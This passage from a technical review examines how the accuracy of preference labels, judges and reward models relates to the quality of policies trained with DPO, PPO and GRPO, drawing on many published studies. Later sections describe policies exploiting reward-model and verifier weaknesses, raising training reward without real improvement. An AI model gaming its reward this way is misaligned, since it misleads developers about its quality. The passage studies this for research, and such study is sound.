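More pairs can make up for less accurate labels. The total signal grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the number of pairs needed is proportional to 1/(1−2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. A developer with 70% accurate labels needs (60/40)², or 2.25, times as many pairs as one with 80% accurate labels.

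The last two columns give the limit on m as a probability, for two values of β. The probability is how often a policy at the limit would write the better answer if the starting model was equally likely to write either one.

| Labels right | Starting signal | Pairs needed, relative to perfect labels | Better answer, β = 0.5 | Better answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 100 | 60% | 88% |
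| 60% | 20% | 25 | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 40% | 6.3 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 60% | 2.8 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.6 | 99% | over 99.9% |

With β at 0.1, a common setting, random label errors hardly limit the final policy, given enough pairs and long enough training. At 0.5, they limit it noticeably. All of this assumes that the policy learns what many pairs have in common, but a large model can also memorize individual pairs, including mislabelled ones.

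By this arithmetic, raising a judge's accuracy from 78% to 80%, the gain that tools brought over ArenaHard on long factual answers, has about the same effect as adding 15% more pairs. More pairs could not replace the gain from 38% to 72% on competition code. At 38%, training moves the policy towards the failed program on average, so more pairs would make the policy worse.

Adding more pairs also doesn't correct systematic errors in a judge with good average accuracy. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs and a judge always picks the longer one. Its labels are as accurate as those of a judge that errs at random on 20% of pairs, but they all favour the longer answer, so nothing limits how far the policy moves towards long answers. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a simple reward model to preference labels is a logistic regression on the differences between the two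 answers' features. The judge's bias becomes a coefficient on length in this regression, and adding data makes the estimate of that coefficient more precise but doesn't remove it.

DPO can push a model well past the winning answers on a feature that consistently separates them from the losing ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on pairs in which the winner had three bold headings and the loser had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When the labels were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed at about 6. Real pairs differ in many other ways, so a judge with a slight bias towards headings would probably do less damage.

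### Labels with errors added on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) corrupted labels by controlled amounts and measured how well the policies trained on them performed. Their 770-million-parameter starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they paired at random. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a conversation. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results, so the fifth premise held by design. The researchers kept the pairs, the starting model and the DPO settings fixed, and repeated each run five to ten times.

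The win rate is how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. When more than 40% were wrong, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but training on completely random labels made the model slightly worse.

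Their β was 0.5, and the limit calculated above also falls faster as the share of wrong labels grows. It drops by 5 points when that share rises from 10% to 20%, and by 19 points when it rises from 40% to 50%. The limit isn't a win rate, so only the shape of the decline is comparable. The limit would also explain why raising β further didn't protect against errors and sometimes made the results worse.

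Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three kinds of label error. In one, every label was equally likely to be flipped. In the other two, errors were more common when the answers were close in quality. At equal error rates, all three did about the same harm. This is a little surprising, because mistakes on close pairs should reduce quality less, but a win rate counts a narrow win as much as a clear one. The errors never depended on a feature such as length, so the experiment tested only random errors.

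Discarding pairs with a small quality gap improved the policies when errors were concentrated in those pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help when errors were spread evenly, and a very strict filter hurt in every case because too few pairs remained. A developer would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers measured the gap with the correct reward model, which a developer wouldn't have.

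About 20% to 40% of the labels used in practice are wrong, according to earlier studies cited in the paper. If the paper's curve applied to other models, raising label accuracy from 60% to 70% would help a policy much more than raising it from 80% to 90%. The paper's models were small even for 2024, but later comparisons of good labellers on larger models also found small differences.

### Labellers whose agreement with people is known

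*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used language models to label pairs of answers, and measured both how often the labels matched people's and how people rated the resulting policies. It trained the policies by reinforcement learning through a reward model, so the results test the labels less directly than DPO would. The labellers were Google PaLM 2 models ranging from Extra-Small to Large, and all the policies started from Extra-Small models.

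| Task | Labellers | Agreement with people's labels | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Large, simple prompt against detailed prompt | 76.1% and 78.0% | People preferred the second policy 59% of the time |
| Summaries | Extra-Small against Large | 62.7% and 78.0% | Beat the starting model 68% and 71% of the time |
| Summaries | Large against people | 78.0% and reference | Beat the starting model 71% and 73% of the time |
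| Helpful replies | Large against people | 69.1% and reference | Beat the starting model 63% and 64% of the time |
| Harmless replies | Large against people | 72.1% and reference | 88% and 76% of replies harmless |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. In the first, a 1.9-point gain in agreement produced a policy that people clearly preferred, while in the second, a 15.3-point gain produced a difference that could be due to chance. Correcting for answer length changed the 59% in the first row to 55% and both figures in the second row to 59%.

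By the DPO arithmetic, raising accuracy from 76.1% to 78.0% strengthens the signal by only 7%, so a 59% preference looks too large to come from the change in accuracy alone. The better prompt defined what makes a good summary and asked the labeller to reason before answering, which may have changed the kind of mistakes as well as their number. Chance may also have contributed. The significance test covers variation among the rated summaries but not between training runs, and the researchers trained only one policy per prompt. They also picked the final version of each policy from four candidates, using another language model's verdicts and a reading of about a dozen examples. Policies trained on the better labels beat the starting model 71% of the time in the main comparison but 67% in this one, a difference as large as the one between the two prompts' policies (63% and 67%). Lee and colleagues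 say that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

The 62.7% labels may have given a good result because many of the Extra-Small labeller's mistakes had little effect on training, although they counted in full against its agreement score. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, this labeller chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the Large one. The researchers averaged the probabilities from both orders and trained on the average instead of a plain verdict. If a labeller's two verdicts conflict, the average will often be close to 50%, and a 50% label does not move the model toward either summary at the start of training.

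The human labels in the last three rows agree perfectly with the reference because they are the reference. They still gave no clear advantage over the AI labels on summaries or helpful replies, and on harmless replies the AI labels produced the better policy. Agreement with people therefore can't be the same as label quality here. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of the summary pairs, so another person would probably have agreed with the AI labeller on some of the pairs counted as its errors.

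### Five judges on the same answers

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, compares five judges by using DPO to train one policy on each judge's labels. The judges labelled the same answers to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each policy's score is its average over twelve benchmarks.

| Judge | Average | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
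|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 64.4 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The averages differ by only 0.7 points. The comparison doesn't include the judges' accuracy, so it can't show how much each extra point of accuracy improves the trained model. UltraFeedback's answers come from models of varying size and type, so many of the pairs are probably easy, and capable judges would give most of those the same label.

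Ordinary training settings mattered more. In a separate test with UltraFeedback data, going through the data once instead of three times raised the average from 53.4 to 57.3. But 0.7 points may not be small compared with what preference tuning achieved. In that separate test, the model scored 55.7 before any preference tuning. If the five policies started from a similar score, they gained between 0.9 and 1.6 points, and the best judge's labels were worth nearly twice as much as the worst judge's. The gap was also wider on the tests that preference tuning is supposed to improve, with 2.2 points on IFEval and 2.9 on AlpacaEval. (The AlpacaEval scores again come from GPT-4 Turbo.)

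### Recent judges used as labellers

Recent papers on judges don't always train a separate policy for each judge. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that doing so would be the strongest test of its new judge. Instead, it sorts eight answers into four random pairs and has each judge pick the winners. Answers picked by the new judge had a creative-writing win rate 7.6 points higher than those picked by a judge trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This result is evidence about selection and doesn't test the fourth premise.

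*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) does train a policy. A model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, a judge compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two verdicts matched. After DPO on just 89 of these pairs, the policy won 18 comparisons with the starting model, lost 2 and tied 4. Repetition, the flaw the judges had mentioned most, disappeared. The labels evidently worked, but this result doesn't show whether labels from a less accurate judge would have worked as well.

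Two other studies examine how the quality of judges relates to the policies trained with them by reinforcement learning. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) varies how the judge gives its verdicts, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains judges to imitate a stronger judge.

### Labels from model size alone

Geng and colleagues went further and removed the judge. They started from the same intermediate model as the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and used the same prompts. For Tulu 3, strong models wrote most of the answers and GPT-4o rated them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, each answer every prompt, and always labelled the larger model's answer as the winner. They then had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs.

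| Answers | Labels | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 57.2 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B | Larger model wins | 63.4 |
| Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B | GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The last two rows are the cleaner comparison, because only the labels changed. The two sets of labels matched on 80.5% of pairs, and the averages were only half a point apart. The accuracy of the two sets could differ by anything from zero to 19.5 points. It would be the same if, for example, each set was right about 89% of the time and their errors were independent.

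Although the averages are similar, scores on individual tests differ in opposite directions. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness (62.4 against 57.7), and lower on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. It also wrote answers about 200 characters longer on the AlpacaEval prompts, and Geng and colleagues think the judge's known bias towards length was the likely cause.

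Labelling by size has systematic errors too. Qwen 3B is easier to trick into answering dangerous requests than Qwen 1.5B, so on that skill the label tends to favour the worse model. Training on the size labels lowered the starting model's score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tulu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the size labels explain at most part of the fall. The 11-benchmark average doesn't include these tests.

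Geng and colleagues also made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, always labelling the larger model's answer as the winner. They measured the quality gap in each dataset as the difference between the two models' average GPT-4o scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained policies improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the winning answers were about as good as the starting model's own, improving them further helped little. Two pairings made the policy worse: the 72B model with the 14B, and the 72B with the 32B. Both answers in those pairs were much better than the starting model's, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

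Geng and colleagues' theory explains why two weak models can teach a stronger one. In a simplified version with right-or-wrong answers, pairs on which the two weak models agree have no effect, and pairs on which they differ push the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. If the teachers are right 60% and 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the better teacher is right on only 55% of the pairs where they differ, so the other 45% of those labels are wrong. The student still improves with enough pairs, as in the DPO calculation, provided that the teachers' errors don't overlap with its own. They prove that such an overlap is rare for randomly chosen teachers when there are many dimensions. Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors may overlap more.

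### Whether labels or pairs matter more

These results can be read as evidence that better labels train better policies. Gao, Alon and Metzler changed only the labels, and the policies got steadily worse as errors increased. Geng and colleagues found that the direction of the labels mattered for ordinary answers as well as for headings. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B Llama model, its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with all the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2 instead.

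The steep losses came when more than 40% of labels were wrong, so they may be of little help in choosing between two decent judges. Policies trained on labels from five capable judges scored within 0.7 points of each other, and changing a fifth of the labels on the Qwen pairs moved the average by half a point. However, benchmark averages may be too insensitive to show how much the choice of judge matters. Reversing every label on the Llama pairs moved the average by only 1.1 points, so half a point between two judges isn't obviously negligible.

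On the other reading, the choice of answers to pair matters more than the labels. Tulu 3's work on instruction following supports this. Its developers had a judge label more than 66,000 pairs, then used a program to keep only the 26,000 in which the winner obeyed the instructions. Adding these pairs raised the IFEval score by just 1 point. In another set of nearly 20,000 pairs, the losing answer was written for a slightly relaxed version of the prompt, so that it broke one of the original instructions. Adding that set raised the score significantly. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a curated set of 190,000 pairs beat the Tulu 3 data by 2 to 3 points on two leaderboard averages, with both starting models. This is weaker evidence, because whole datasets can differ in their labels as well as their answers.

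Wider gaps also make labels more accurate, which is the best objection to this reading. Suppose that answer quality is normally distributed with the same spread for two models. The better model writes the better answer 64% of the time if their averages are half a standard deviation apart, and 92% of the time if they are two standard deviations apart. The gap and the accuracy of the size labels therefore changed together across the 21 Qwen datasets, so either could have caused the improvement. Actively selecting pairs from an existing pool may not help much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection for DPO during training, and its title suggests that active selection has little or no advantage.

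Both readings are compatible if the trained model's quality depends on the average quality gap between the answer labelled as the winner and the one labelled as the loser. A developer can widen that gap with more accurate labels or with answers that differ more. In the normal model, a judge's labels give a fraction r of the gap that perfect labels would give, where r is the correlation between score and quality. Suppose, as an illustrative guess, that one model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The average gap on random pairs would then be 0.56 with perfect labels, 0.46 with 80% accuracy, and 0.33 with 70% accuracy. If the levelling-off at 0.55 applied to such pairs, better labels would keep helping almost up to perfect accuracy.

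When the two answers in a pair come from models of clearly different strength, most of the quality gap between them exists before any judge compares them, so a better judge can add little. A more accurate judge should therefore matter most when the policy writes both answers itself. Of the labeller comparisons above, only Gao, Alon and Metzler's used pairs written entirely by a single model. It showed the clearest effect of label accuracy, although it also covered a much wider range of error rates than the others.

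## Reward-model accuracy and the result of reinforcement learning

Most of the policies in the last section learned from pairs that a judge labelled before training. In reinforcement learning, a reward model or judge scores the policy's new answers throughout training. Its errors can grow as those answers change, so whether a more accurate reward model or judge produces a better policy depends on the third premise as well as the fourth.

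Reinforcement learning also uses more of the information in a score than best-of-n does. Best-of-n picks the top candidate whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10, while reinforcement learning raises or lowers an answer's probability by more when its score is further from the usual score for the prompt.

### Seventeen reward models in PPO

Malik and colleagues tested some of their reward models in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that had written the candidates for their best-of-16 test, separately with each of 17 reward models. Each model's score is its average over nine benchmarks. The starting model scored 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned directly from preference data that Malik and colleagues also used for their reward models, scored 60.3.

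| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, with Tulu 3 preference data | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu-based, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu-based, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

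The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result in this group, calculated from the published scores, is −0.26, but with so few models this is not evidence of a link in either direction. Best-of-16 results don't predict the PPO results either (correlation −0.11).

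Part of this levelling off may come from how Malik and colleagues reported the results. For each reward model, they give the best checkpoint from several training settings, so they had several chances to get a good policy from each one. A developer who does only one training run might see larger differences between reward models.

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and made the best choices in best-of-16. In PPO they did badly, and one barely improved the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B were trained from the same base model but had different later training. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

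Unfamiliar text at the start of training is an unlikely explanation, because the best-of-16 candidates came from the same model that PPO started with. A more likely cause is the size of the scores or the answers that the policy learned to write later. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model's family, which may have contributed. They didn't establish the cause, and three reward models built on one Llama model are a small sample.

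The two Skywork-only reward models were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, and the policies trained with them also did worse than the top group. But these reward models also made poor choices in best-of-16, so their weakness isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the PPO result is 0.72. Without the three models trained on reversed labels, it is −0.72, compared with 0.65 for best-of-16. A developer who picked the highest scorer from this list would have got one of the worst policies. The negative correlation comes mostly from the Llama-based models, so it doesn't mean that accuracy harms a policy.

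Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for PPO. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's model line, instead of using the finished reward model. The necessary score seems fairly low, since 49.8 was enough on a benchmark where guessing gives about 25. One of the reward models with reversed labels scored only 41.4 and still raised the policy to 56.4, as high as any of the Llama-based reward models did.

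### Larger reward models and the choice of prompts

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had already found that large improvements in reward models led to small improvements in policies. Their policy was Tulu 2 13B, an older model built on Llama 2. They trained reward models of two sizes, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of datasets, and used each one for both best-of-16 selection and PPO training.

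| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The starting model averaged 56.8 over the 11 benchmarks. Moving from the 13B to the 70B UltraFeedback reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-n selection, but the gain from PPO rose only from 5.4 to 6.0 points. The 13B mixture reward model scored 18.8 points higher on RewardBench than the 13B UltraFeedback model, but PPO with it produced a slightly worse policy.

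Averaging scores across many benchmarks may hide some of the benefit of a better reward model. The 70B UltraFeedback model's advantage came largely from GSM8K, where its policy scored 12 points above the starting model's 46. When the training prompts came from GSM8K's training set, the best policy reached 62. Scores on factual knowledge hardly changed in any of the experiments, so no reward model could have shown much of an advantage there.

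Whether a better reward model helped also depended on the training prompts. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse GSM8K results with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, possibly because it generalized poorly to questions unlike those in its training data. A stronger reward model may therefore improve maths performance, but only if the training prompts contain maths that the reward model can judge.

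### How the size of scores affects training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the weak link between accuracy and training results. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give them all nearly the same score, which leaves the policy very little to learn from.

As an illustration, take three equally likely answers with true qualities of 0, 1 and 2. Reward model A scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which is the right order. Reward model B scores them 1, 0 and 2, which gets one of the three pairs wrong. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each answer, an update changes the number for answer y by an amount proportional to

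$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score on the prompt. For the best answer, this is ⅓ × 0.01 with A and ⅓ × 1 with B, so B pushes the policy towards the best answer 100 times as hard. B also pushes down the middle answer and leaves the worst one where it is, so the average true quality rises only 50 times as fast.

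For equally likely answers, the initial rise in quality is proportional to the covariance of score and quality, which is a product of three things:

$$\text{correlation} \times \text{spread of scores} \times \text{spread of quality}$$

B's scores correlate half as strongly with quality as A's, but have 100 times the spread. Pairwise accuracy gives information about the correlation but not the spread.

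Razin and colleagues measure the spread as *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers a policy currently writes for a prompt. They prove that the time it takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(\text{average reward variance})^{1/3}}$$

If one reward model has a thousandth of another's variance, its minimum time is ten times as long. The result holds for both true quality and the reward model's own score.

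They also prove that reinforcement learning can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model is fast if it scores one good answer far above all others and the policy already produces that answer fairly often. In best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

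Which reward model works better can also depend on the policy. A reward model that separates one policy's answers but gives another's nearly equal scores will train the first policy much faster. These comparisons between reward models assume exact updates and the simple policy with one number per answer, so the experiments are an important check on them.

### Testing reward variance

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on its labels, varying the mix of training pairs from the policy (Pythia-2.8B) and from UltraFeedback. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. The table shows three of the five trained reward models.

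| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, the true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy with each reward model using RLOO, which takes less compute than PPO. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The compressed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did, and early in training one of the weaker reward models did better than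 ArmoRM itself.

Those correlations cover only six reward models, including the deliberately compressed one, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may relate differently to improvement in other sets of reward models. Among the five trained normally, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rose together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered in ordinary cases. The reward model with the highest variance had the lowest accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. Ranking the five by accuracy on the policy's own answers would have given much the same order as ranking them by variance. The failure of the first premise is therefore at least as important as score size for these models.

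The early advantage of high variance also didn't last. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the weaker reward models and sometimes fell, so accuracy matters more as training continues.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but it didn't raise true reward the most because the model was too inaccurate.

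*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) makes the related point that benchmarks testing only accuracy can miss problems with calibration, meaning whether the sizes of scores are sensible. The ties section of RewardBench 2 tests calibration to some extent.

### What normalization does to the argument

Low variance is easy to fix when it comes only from the units of the scores. A developer could multiply A's scores by 100. With no KL penalty, this has the same effect as taking larger training steps, and A would then train the policy twice as fast as B.

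Razin and colleagues anticipated this and put all their reward models on the same scale before training. But a single scale for all prompts doesn't help if most of the variation in a reward model's scores is between prompts, or comes from answers that the policy never writes. For Landesberg's main judge, 74% of the variance in scores was between prompts, and a policy can't learn from that part because it can't change the prompt.

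Some algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt separately. The best known is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The strength and direction of the push on each answer is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{group average}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}$$

In the example, A's three scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and B's become 0, −1.22 and 1.22. Both reward models now reinforce the best answer equally, but true quality rises twice as fast with A. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the spread of scores from the product above, leaving the correlation and the spread of quality. In the normal model, pairwise accuracy determines the correlation, so this normalization should restore much of the link between accuracy and training, at least for the first updates.

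Normalization also magnifies noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which become almost identical after normalization. Suppose, for illustration, that these are the true qualities and that the judge adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise then accounts for about 1% of the variance in the first group's scores and 60% in the second's, yet both groups have equal weight in the policy update. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO, in which the minimum noise in an update is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

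The experiments don't settle whether dividing by the standard deviation helps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results with an ordinary reward model, whose scores are fine-grained and noisy, but made little difference when rewards were rare and free of noise. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), leaving it out made training more stable when most rewards were nearly the same. Training in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* also improved faster without it.

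*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), by contrast, argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation works as an adaptive step size. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with separate rewards for correct tool use and correct format used the right format 76% of the time after ordinary GRPO training and 0% of the time without the division. Its average accuracy on the tool tasks changed by less than a percentage point.

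Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for policies trained with GRPO, which normalizes rewards. This is plausible because, when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, the policy learns slowly without normalization and may learn mostly from noise with it.

### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, go further and claim that moderately accurate reward models give better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality or completeness of long answers to factual questions. They varied the number of training steps to get versions with accuracies from 44% to 77%, then used these to train three sizes of T5, a family of language models from 2020, with PPO. On all three tasks, a moderately accurate reward model produced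 the best policy.

This is weak evidence for a paradox. The separate reward models that scored the finished policies were right only 70% to 78% of the time, about as often as the best reward models in the experiment. The researchers also compared many combinations of reward model and training length and picked out the highest result. If the results are noisy, the highest can easily fall in the middle of the accuracy range, even when accuracy helps a little.

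Their explanation partly agrees with the theory of reward variance. On relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave rewards that varied more than those of the most accurate model. On factuality, its rewards varied less. The results are compatible with a weak link between accuracy and policy quality, but they are not a reason to prefer a less accurate reward model.

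### Human votes on policies from nine reward models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence that accuracy can predict the quality of a trained policy, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models score the same 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the winner and one at a randomly drawn rank became the loser. They then used DPO to train one policy on each of the nine sets of pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the policies.

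The accuracy column below shows how often each reward model preferred a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over five benchmarks. The Arena scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way.

| Reward model | Accuracy on right-or-wrong pairs | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
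| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the policies were clearly better than the starting model, and four showed no improvement. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning about 56% of votes against it. Larger reward models did not always produce better policies. The 340-billion-parameter model produced the worst one, and InternLM2's 7B version produced a policy that scored 31 points higher than the 20B version's policy.

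The correlation between the accuracy and Arena columns is about 0.60. Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena results better, and Frick and colleagues report a headline correlation of 0.77. Ranking the reward models by their weaker categories of prompt, instead of by their averages, raised that correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this may be because a policy can exploit a reward model wherever it is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results, but they had deliberately picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation for the scores to predict.

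Some of the agreement could reflect shared taste, because both the test votes and the final votes came from Chatbot Arena. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on right-or-wrong pairs didn't change. Frick was also first author on the release of the Athene models, and the two Athene reward models came top. However, the voters couldn't tell which policies had been trained with them.

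The same test of human votes doesn't predict the PPO results for Malik and colleagues' top nine reward models (the correlation is 0.12). A likely reason is that Frick and colleagues' method resembles selection more than PPO. It uses only the order of the scores, so reward variance has no effect. All the answers also come from the starting model, so the reward model never scores text from a later version of the policy. The studies also used different policies and measures of success. Even so, developers have more reason to trust accuracy when labeling a fixed set of answers for DPO than when running PPO.

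### Answers that change during training

In best-of-n, selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If training maximizes the score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

To illustrate, suppose again that 2% of a model's answers have a flaw that the reward model overrates. It scores them 0.5 higher than all the others, which have roughly equal scores, and β is 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used in their main runs. The flawed answers then become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the rest, and make up 99.8% of the ideal policy's answers. In best-of-16 they would win 28% of the time. Developers usually stop training well before the policy reaches this limit, but training can make a rare error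 far more common than selection can.

An accuracy test on a fixed set of answers can miss such errors, because the policy hasn't yet learned to produce the answers that cause them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found this with verifiers, the programs or models that check maths answers during training. Rule-based programs often rejected correct answers, and did so more often as the policy got stronger. Language models were more accurate on fixed tests, but policies could exploit them more easily, which raised the training reward without a matching improvement in maths. Verifiers that directly classify an answer as right or wrong were considerably harder to exploit than those that write out their judgement. Someone choosing between a rule-based verifier and a model by accuracy alone could therefore pick the wrong one.

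Judges of open-ended answers have the same problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compared ordinary judges with judges that reason before giving a score. As training with an ordinary judge continued, the policy's scores from that judge kept rising, but its scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges were substantially different. In a related result, Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training kept raising AlpacaEval scores while IFEval and GSM8K scores fell.

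*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the more optimistic claim that training language models is robust to erroneous rewards. For random errors, that would agree with Gao, Alon and Metzler's findings on noisy DPO labels. But an error rate doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which may be why Wen and colleagues saw very different amounts of overoptimization at similar accuracy.

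Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate websites and apps, describes WebRL, a system that trains its reward model on the policy's own attempts at a task. This makes it harder for the policy to drift towards behaviour the reward model has never seen, but the survey still lists the reliability of judges under prolonged training as an unsolved problem.

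## Which judge scores the fine-tuned model

Developers often report a fine-tuned model's chat quality as a win rate, and another language model usually picks the winners, as GPT-4 Turbo does in AlpacaEval. If the fine-tuned model learned from one judge's labels and a similar judge scores it, the same biases affect both steps. A higher win rate can then mean better answers, answers closer to what the judges favour, or both. This casts doubt on the fifth premise, that the downstream score measures what the labels were meant to track.

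### How two policies can change places

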